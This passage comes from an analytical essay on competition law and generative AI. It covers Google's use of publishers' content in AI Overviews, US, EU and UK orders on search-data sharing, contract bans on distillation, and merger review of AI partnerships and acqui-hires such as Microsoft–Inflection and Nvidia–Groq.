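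OpenAI's records of conversations with ChatGPT users look least like an essential facility. OpenAI collected them for its own use, so *Bronner* would apply in full, and Anthropic's rise suggests that a rival can compete without them. A rival that wanted to serve ChatGPT's existing customers might still benefit if those customers could transfer their chat histories, which requires only the customer's consent.

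### Publishers who cannot leave Google

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, draw on pages that its crawler collects for search. Publishers could tell Google not to train Gemini on their articles, but they could keep those articles out of AI Overviews only by restricting how the articles appeared in ordinary results.

Suppose a newspaper gets half its readers from Google. If AI answers cut those visits by a fifth, the newspaper loses a tenth of its readers, but if it leaves Google it loses half, so it will stay even if Google pays nothing. Google's position in search therefore lets it get current articles free, while OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year.

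In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. It is also looking at YouTube, where creators must let Google use their uploads but rival developers are not allowed to train on them.

In June 2026, Google announced an opt-out from its AI search features (Reuters, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with replies due on 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the publishers' answers may decide whether the opt-out is enough. In October, five French publishers' groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France that July. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French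 publisher groups over AI Overviews* that fines could reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

Publishers have good reason to doubt that an opt-out will help much. If ten newspapers cover the same election and one opts out, Google can write its answer from the other nine. The newspaper that opted out still loses readers to the answer, and no longer has a link in it. An opt-out is worth more to a publisher with exclusive reporting. The others have a weak bargaining position, which explains why a French press association asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

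The American publisher Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, some months after the education company Chegg brought a similar case. Penske said AI Overviews appeared on about a fifth of searches that linked to its sites. It alleges that Google sends search traffic only to publishers who supply material for its AI.

*Trinko* gives Google a strong defence if the court sees the case as a complaint that Google won't offer search traffic on better terms. Penske needs the court to see it instead as a forced exchange, in which Google uses its monopoly in one market to obtain an input for another. Penske can point to a ruling that Google has such a monopoly, though Google has appealed.

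### The UK's conduct requirements

In October 2025, Britain's CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search, so it can set rules for the company without proving an abuse. In June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI features and to attribute their material more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Google must not lower the ranking of sites that opt out, and it said it would offer the same controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The order came within eight months of the designation, far faster than a court case, but publishers still have to negotiate any payment themselves.

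Two more requirements followed that month. Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search* reports that Google must rank businesses fairly and let users transfer their search data to authorised services, such as rewards platforms. Portability respects privacy because each user decides whether to share, but a rival that needs the searches of millions of people would have to persuade each of them. A fourth requirement would help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. The CMA published revised proposals in September and was still analysing the responses in late October, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

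### What Google must share in the United States

Judge Mehta ordered Google to share data, even though *Trinko* makes such duties rare, as part of the remedy after Google had broken the law through its exclusive distribution contracts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) cites *Trinko* only for the rule that a court must be able to explain and supervise a duty to deal. It adds that once the government has proved a violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour.

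The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share two kinds of data. The first is a list of every page in its web index, with each page's address, the dates Google first saw and last crawled it, a spam score and the type of device it suits. A rival could use this list to decide what to crawl, but would still have to collect the pages. The second is the user data behind Glue, which records how people interact with results, and RankEmbed, which matches the meaning of a query to relevant pages. Google has to release this user data at least twice, and the court will set the number. Google's algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models remain private.

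Google may charge only the marginal cost of supplying each copy. Recipients may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product, and may not pass it on without permission. Google (2025) had argued that resale would endanger users' privacy and defeat the purpose of the remedy.

To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete in or with search. It must requalify every year, a condition Google asked for and the enforcers called red tape. Mehta thought that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would qualify without difficulty.

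Qualified companies can also buy Google's search results for five years, on terms no worse than other customers get. In the first year they may use those results for at most 40% of their American queries, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own technology. Only queries from human users qualify. The judgment excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them, and a chatbot often turns one question into several searches of its own, so this condition may matter more to AI companies than the 40% limit.

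Generative AI shaped the remedies throughout. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolised. Mehta included them because they compete with search engines to answer general questions, and wrote that Google "cannot be permitted to leverage its dominance in general search" into AI. The market definition determined whether Google had broken the law, but did not limit the remedy to products in those markets. However, Mehta restricted the remedy's definition of AI products to those whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The enforcers' wording would have covered AI features in Gmail and Google Photos.

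For the same reason, Google may not require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to get its app store, or forbid them to carry rival chatbots. It can still pay for default placement, but its distribution agreements can last no more than a year. The judgment runs for six years from February 2026, and a five-member technical committee monitors it.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the liability finding but reverse the decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google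 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). If Google wins on liability, its duty to share data also ends.

The details remain in dispute. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the enforcers of seeking more than Mehta intended.

### What Google must share in Europe

The Digital Markets Act already requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised search data on fair terms. Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, charging roughly €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarter of data, which was on average 4.5 months old. PPC Land reports that the programme attracted one licensee, which has acquired only a small sample.

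In July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must do, and Google must start sharing data in January 2027. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an AI chatbot must search the web and have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year to qualify for the data. It must also either have operated there for two years or be under two years old with more than €50 million of investment. A small chatbot start-up would therefore have to grow before it could get the data.

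| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Remedy for unlawful monopolisation | Digital Markets Act |
| User data | Data behind two ranking systems | Queries, rankings, views and clicks |
| How often | At least twice in six years | Continuing, at least seven days after each search |
| Price | Marginal cost | Extra cost plus a limited return on capital |
| Use in AI | Allowed for products that answer users' questions | Allowed for search functions, but not to train general-purpose models |
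| Google's search results | On sale for five years, with a falling limit | Not included |
| Duration | To February 2032 | Up to five years for each recipient |

European recipients will get fresher data, which helps with news and new websites. Developers will not be able to improve a foundation model with this data, but they can use it to help a chatbot find the right page, which the Commission regards as the main advantage Google's own chatbots have over ChatGPT and Claude.

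### Privacy and the incentive to invest

Search records can identify people even without their names. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and reporters identified one woman from the searches listed under her number.

Google's European programme released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That rule removed 90 to 100% of distinct queries, but only 30 to 40% of total searches. Small search engines already see common queries often, so the rare queries Google withheld were the most useful part of the data.

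The Commission's method instead breaks the link between one user's searches, which AOL had mistakenly left in place. It also removes queries with rare terms, such as full names and street addresses, and ensures that each user shares a location, language and type of device with at least 1,000 others. A search for "cheap plumber open on Sunday evening" could probably stay in the data, even if hardly anyone had typed those exact words. Without the link between searches, a rival may lose some information about how people rephrase a failed search.

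Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its security team needed less than two hours to identify users under the draft rules. The Commission ordered outside tests and revised the rules before adopting them, so the claim does not show that the final version is unsafe. PPC Land also reports that Alphabet confirmed paying several respondents to take part in the public consultation, which is a reason to check their technical arguments carefully.

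Anonymising the searcher does not protect everyone named in a search. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the EU's data protection board, points out that data protection law still covers those people. She also warns that the Commission's method might not be enough elsewhere. Conversations with a chatbot would be much harder to anonymise, because people describe their illnesses and quarrels over many messages, which make little sense when separated.

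How far sharing weakens investment depends on why the owner collected the data. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on expert examples that will earn it $120 million. If it had to give rivals copies at marginal cost and then earned only $30 million, it would not buy them. Sharing is less likely to deter Google from collecting click records, because it collects them while running a search engine that advertising pays for. The Commission allows a higher price if Google shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it.

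AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* raises the more serious concern that competitors will copy Google instead of investing. The falling limit on purchased results and the EU's ban on systematically replicating them are sensible responses. The Knight-Georgetown Institute instead fears that Mehta cut the enforcers' proposals so far that the data will be of little use. Success will mean that rivals' own results improve, especially for rare queries. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies could succeed even if Google stays in first place.

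Supervision also costs money and leaves gaps. Rivals must pass outside audits, but DuckDuckGo asks who will check the costs that Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

### Bans on learning from a model's answers

AI developers withhold data of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell answers from their models but forbid customers to use those answers to develop competing models. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, can be very cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. At $10 per million tokens, a rival could buy that many 5,000-token answers for $40,000.

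Developers say such copying would let rivals profit from research they had not paid for, and that a copy may lack the original's safeguards against misuse. The bans are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The competition objection to the bans is that they keep customers from using answers they have paid for to become rivals. It is stronger because the same developers defend their right to train on other people's writing without permission. But a publisher that loses a fair-use case loses only a copyright claim, and may still impose conditions on customers by contract.

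In the United States, a developer that refuses outright to sell answers to a rival would almost always be acting lawfully under *Trinko*. A ban in a customer contract is an agreement, so a plaintiff could challenge it under section 1 of the Sherman Act, or under Article 101 in the EU. The analyst would consider the combined effect of all the leading developers' bans, because a newcomer gains little from having several suppliers if they all impose the same term.

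A newcomer barred from training on a closed model's answers can still train on answers from open-weight models such as R1. If those models are about four months behind the frontier, as Mozilla estimates, the bans mostly delay newcomers. The delay would matter more for skills that open models lack. For those skills, a narrower contract term might protect the developer's investment well enough. It could forbid bulk copying of a model's general abilities but let a hospital use the answers to train a small model that sorts the hospital's records.

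## Reviewing mergers, partnerships and mass hires

A developer that cannot copy a rival's model may be able to buy the rival, invest in it or hire the people who built it. Competition authorities can stop such deals when they harm competition, but only if the law lets them review the deals. In a review, they identify the markets the deal affects and consider whether the firms compete and whether the deal would let one of them cut off an input that others need. Most published reviews of AI partnerships ended before the authority had examined any market.

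### When hiring a team counts as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone who worked at Inflection, a start-up with its own foundation models and a chatbot called Pi. Two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, went on to lead Microsoft's consumer AI division. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy the company, which kept Pi and its intellectual property and turned to selling AI to businesses.

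British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. In a 2015 case about cross-Channel ferries, the Supreme Court held that "bare assets" do not count, so buying equipment and recruiting staff on the open market is not a merger. The CMA applied that distinction in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It considered whether Microsoft got more than it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately, and whether the extra value arose because those people and assets had already been combined at Inflection.

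Microsoft argued that each employee had chosen to resign and accept its offer, that no minimum number had to accept, and that hiring a rival's staff is part of a competitive labour market. The CMA gave more weight to the fact that the core team had moved together and carried on Inflection's plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft. The team brought shared projects and ways of working that no recruiter could have assembled on the open market. Because AI products become outdated so quickly, the CMA also regarded the people who develop them as the core of the business. It concluded that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence.

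Ordinary recruitment should still escape review. A developer that hires five engineers from five rivals gets talented people but no existing project. The outcome is less clear if a company hires a rival's 20 best researchers and leaves the other 200. The CMA sets no minimum size, so review would depend on whether those 20 could continue a distinct activity.

### Counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's

The CMA also needed a sufficient link to the UK. Inflection's UK turnover was too low to meet the turnover test, so the CMA relied on the share of supply test. Two firms meet it if together they supply at least 25% of some kind of product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share. The category does not have to be a relevant market. The CMA chose chatbots and measured shares by UK visits to 14 chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60 to 70%, and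 Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed no more than 5 percentage points of that.

Nearly all of this share belonged to ChatGPT. Microsoft's Copilot also had no more than 5%, so without ChatGPT, Microsoft and Inflection would have had at most 10% and failed the test on this measure. The CMA counted ChatGPT because it believed that Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, had given Microsoft "material influence". This is the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law. A company with material influence can affect another's commercial policy but not decide it.

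Treating partners as one firm can greatly change measures of concentration. Barnett (2026) reports in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 75% of the American chatbot market in December 2025 and Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4%. Combining them would raise the HHI by 1,410 points (2 × 75 × 9.4). That would overstate concentration if the two companies still competed hard for the same users, but counting them separately would ignore Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

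Since January 2025 the CMA has had another way to review purchases of start-ups with few sales. It can review a deal if one firm has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of turnover in the UK, and the other has some link to the UK. The two firms need not sell the same thing.

### Why the CMA cleared the Inflection deal

The CMA examined the deal's effects worldwide on consumer chatbots and on foundation models. It considered them separately because a foundation model usually needs fine-tuning and safeguards before consumers can use it as a chatbot. It also thought chatbots built for a particular company's needs differed from free consumer ones, even though some people use free chatbots at work.

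Microsoft objected that a chatbot market was artificial, since most generative AI products let users type into a chat window and assistants serve many purposes. The CMA left the market's boundaries open because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition under any plausible definition.

The evidence showed that Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Pi's share barely changed in early 2024, while Claude's rose from under 5% to between 5 and 10%. Inflection's models did well on benchmarks, and the company had trained Pi to respond to people's feelings. But Microsoft rarely mentioned Inflection in its internal documents, although it followed other competitors closely in them. Several competitors barely knew Inflection's products, and others said that rival chatbots could respond to emotions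 too. Inflection had only begun to offer its models to businesses, and potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing distinctive about them.

This is convincing evidence about Pi, but weaker evidence about what the team might have built next. Competitors gave the CMA no evidence on whether Inflection could have become stronger, and companies that have never tested a rival's product are poorly placed to judge the rival's future. The CMA had described the team as the core of the business to establish that it could review the deal, yet it judged the threat to competition largely by Pi, the team's existing product. The two views are compatible if the team was good but replaceable. One person the CMA interviewed did name other teams as equally strong, and the CMA thought competitors could easily copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them.

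Other authorities struggled to establish jurisdiction over the deal. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to review it, but withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer deals that their own merger rules did not cover. Germany's authority agreed that the deal was a merger, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for it to review the deal. Italy, however, was able to use its call-in power to bring the Run:ai merger to the Commission.

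### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft's early influence over OpenAI helped the CMA review the Inflection deal but prevented it from reviewing the OpenAI partnership. The CMA has four months to act after a merger becomes public, so when it opened a case in December 2023, it was years too late to review the 2019 investment. It had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The CMA could still act if Microsoft had since gained "de facto control", the ability to decide OpenAI's commercial policy, but *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (CMA, 2025) concludes that Microsoft had not.

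The CMA opened the case after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. But it had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition in which most employees threatened to leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them.

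Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had no right to appoint a director. Being the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing gave it more leverage. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, then gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft could put pressure on it. In January 2025, after OpenAI's demand for computing grew rapidly, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. In March, the CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, relying particularly on this change. The looser terms may well have helped competition, but the CMA did not order them and could not make Microsoft keep them.

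The CMA closed the case on jurisdictional grounds, so it did not assess any market. It had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud computing and in software such as office programs, and about competition between Microsoft's and OpenAI's models and chatbots. It stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

### A part-owner's incentive to cut off rivals

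An investor with a partial stake can have a stronger reason to cut off rivals than a full owner. Suppose OpenAI earns $100 million a year in profit by supplying models to a company whose office software competes with Microsoft's. If OpenAI stopped, some customers would move to Microsoft, which would earn an extra $40 million. If Microsoft owned all of OpenAI, cutting off the rival would cost it $60 million overall, so it would keep supplying the models. But if Microsoft received only 20% of OpenAI's profit, it would lose $20 million there and gain $40 million on its own software, leaving it $20 million better off.

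OpenAI would lose the full $100 million, so it would resist unless Microsoft could put pressure on it. An authority therefore needs to know how the partners share profits and how much influence the investor has. The CMA found one case that resembles the example. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's models anyway, so it kept access to the input. OpenAI also consulted Microsoft about putting ChatGPT on Apple's devices. Microsoft seems to have accepted that deal, and it went ahead.

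### The Anthropic stakes

The CMA also reviewed Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and closed both cases for lack of jurisdiction. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British turnover was too low for a review of Amazon's stake and that the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

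Anthropic had both Amazon and Google as investors, so it depended less on either than OpenAI had on Microsoft. Both reportedly held non-voting shares, but the lack of votes can't be decisive, since Microsoft had influenced OpenAI mainly through computing and contracts. The Amazon decision may also soon lose its value as a precedent, because Anthropic's sales have grown greatly since 2024. A future deal that gave Amazon or Google more control could qualify for review even if the earlier ones did not.

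### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC could study the same partnerships without first proving that any of them was a merger, because it has a general power to demand information from companies. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on the companies' internal documents and gives these publicly reported sums.

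| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it, so the whole investment could return to Google. The FTC found documents in which several companies linked their investments to the developers' spending, although one cloud company publicly maintained that these were separate decisions. In the documents, one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it would risk little by building data centres for its partner, because it could use them itself or rent them to others if the partner ran out of money.

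The developers got computing at discounts that were sometimes much larger than some advertised discounts. The FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar prices. If they had not, a new developer without a cloud partner would pay more for the same chips. The staff also thought a partnership might give a cloud company a reason to limit the computing it offered to other developers, but did not report that any company had done so.

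Several partnerships limited what developers could offer to other cloud companies. At least one effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, so the developer could not release a new model first, or offer a substantially better one, through its own service. Such a clause protects the cloud company's investment and gives its customers prompt access to new models. It also weakens competition between the partner's cloud and the developer's direct sales, which may otherwise be close substitutes for a business that buys tokens.

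Data moved in both directions. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which the leading developers normally forbid customers to do. At least one developer sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products, which could include material that no outsider can buy. Cloud companies also received confidential information, which in one case included weekly revenue trends. This information can help a cloud company plan data centres, but it can also help the company compete with its partner, because all three cloud companies develop their own models.

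The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said they used "market" only in its everyday sense. An analyst can therefore use the report to identify possible harms, but not to calculate a partner's share of a relevant market. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, called the study's importance under the Trump administration uncertain.

### Licences and hires after Inflection

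Large technology companies continued to combine licences with hiring. In August 2024 Google licensed the technology of the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its founders. In July 2025 it made a similar deal with Windsurf, reportedly for $2.4 billion, after OpenAI's plan to buy the company collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some researchers, and the coding company Cognition bought the rest of the business days later. In January 2026 Google DeepMind hired the chief executive and several engineers of Hume AI, which specialised in recognising emotion in speech. Meta had also hired Scale AI's chief executive as part of its investment in that company.

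American notification rules may help explain this structure. Companies must tell the authorities about large purchases of shares or assets and then wait before completing them. Officials generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, but not a non-exclusive one, and employees do not count as assets. A company can therefore pay billions for a non-exclusive licence and a team without the usual wait, though the authorities could still investigate afterwards. The Justice Department was reportedly examining Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025, and in January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said his agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

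In the largest of these deals, in December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for inference, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, although investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. The licence was not exclusive, and Groq kept its cloud business. No authority appears to have published a decision on the deal.

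Under the CMA's reasoning in the Inflection case, Groq's team and technology might well count as an enterprise. The competition question would be harder than for Inflection. Judged by market shares, the deal would seem to do little harm, because Groq's sales were tiny beside Nvidia's, but Groq offered customers an alternative for inference. Nvidia could have paid the high price to get useful technology, to remove a future rival, or for both reasons. A reviewer would check Nvidia's documents for forecasts of Groq's growth and of Nvidia's own chip prices with and without the deal.

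### Whether partnerships create challengers or remove them

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks most of these deals help competition. Developers are good at building models, while large technology companies can supply capital and computing at the scale developers need. He argues that venture capital firms might have refused to risk so much money on OpenAI, which was also too young to sell shares to the public. Without its partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI might have stayed an obscure start-up, and Google would have faced a weaker challenger. He thinks anyone who objects to the partnership should explain how OpenAI could have entered as quickly without it.

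His argument is strongest for 2019, when OpenAI had no products to sell, and weaker for the terms that remained in force later. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft, so by then it had other sources of money. An authority could accept that a partnership made entry possible and still question whether it needed years of exclusivity.

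Barnett also doubts that Microsoft could shut out rivals through OpenAI, because Microsoft has no votes there and OpenAI has made deals with Apple, Oracle and other companies. But Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI gained some of the independence Barnett describes after authorities began investigating. For example, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 and later loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing.

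Microsoft has backed several developers, which Barnett sees as a hedge against uncertainty about which part of the industry will be most valuable. He gives inconsistent counts of the AI companies in Microsoft's portfolio, with about 96 in the text and 25 in a table. The table names five model developers: Adept, G42, Inflection, Mistral and OpenAI. Microsoft's investment did not keep two of these possible challengers independent. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of its team.

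Critics reply that such deals can remove the firms most likely to challenge the leaders, and the CMA warned that established firms could use partnerships "to quash competitive threats". A deal may also remove the investor as a challenger. The FTC found that executives at one cloud company thought it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. If that company stopped developing its own model, customers lost a possible competitor with plenty of money and computing power. But a cloud company, possibly the same one, described partnerships in its documents as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. A partnership used that way could eventually add a competitor.

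Authorities may underestimate the harm if they review hires one at a time. Suppose large companies hire the teams of ten start-ups, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming a serious rival. An authority might clear every deal because each start-up would probably have failed. But there was a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of the ten would have succeeded.

Blocking all ten deals could also do harm. Investors fund risky start-ups partly because they hope to sell them, so fewer of these ten start-ups might have existed under a stricter rule. An authority could reduce this conflict by asking who else would have bought the company or hired its team. Cognition's purchase of the rest of Windsurf shows that a smaller firm is sometimes willing to buy. A sale to such a firm would give investors some return, though probably at a lower price, and might preserve a challenger.

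### What undefined markets cost later cases

The CMA reviewed five AI partnerships or mass hires in 2024 and 2025, including Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral. None of its decisions settled the definition of a relevant market.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome | Relevant market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not examined |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Cleared | Two considered and left open |
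| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply too low | Not examined |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not examined |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No change in level of control | Not examined |

Authorities have defined markets more readily for the industry's inputs, as the CMA did for pictures in Getty/Shutterstock and the European Commission did for chips in Nvidia/Run:ai, than for chatbots and models. New cases about chatbots and models have almost no earlier market definitions to build on. A company that plans to buy a chatbot maker cannot tell whether an authority will count search engines, office assistants or agents among the chatbot maker's competitors. A plaintiff such as xAI has to collect its own evidence on switching, and the defendant can argue that no authority has settled on the proposed market.

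Leaving the market definition open can still be sensible. When the definition would not change the result, as with Inflection, neither side has much reason to contest it thoroughly. A firm ruling from 2024 might also be out of date by now.

The CMA could make later cases easier by publishing evidence of where customers would switch, even when it leaves the market boundary open. In the Getty case, it published the share of customers who would have switched to each competitor. Its Inflection decision gives broad ranges for website visits but no comparable figures on where Pi's users would have gone. If an authority collected and published such figures for chatbots, later analysts could use them to test several possible markets.
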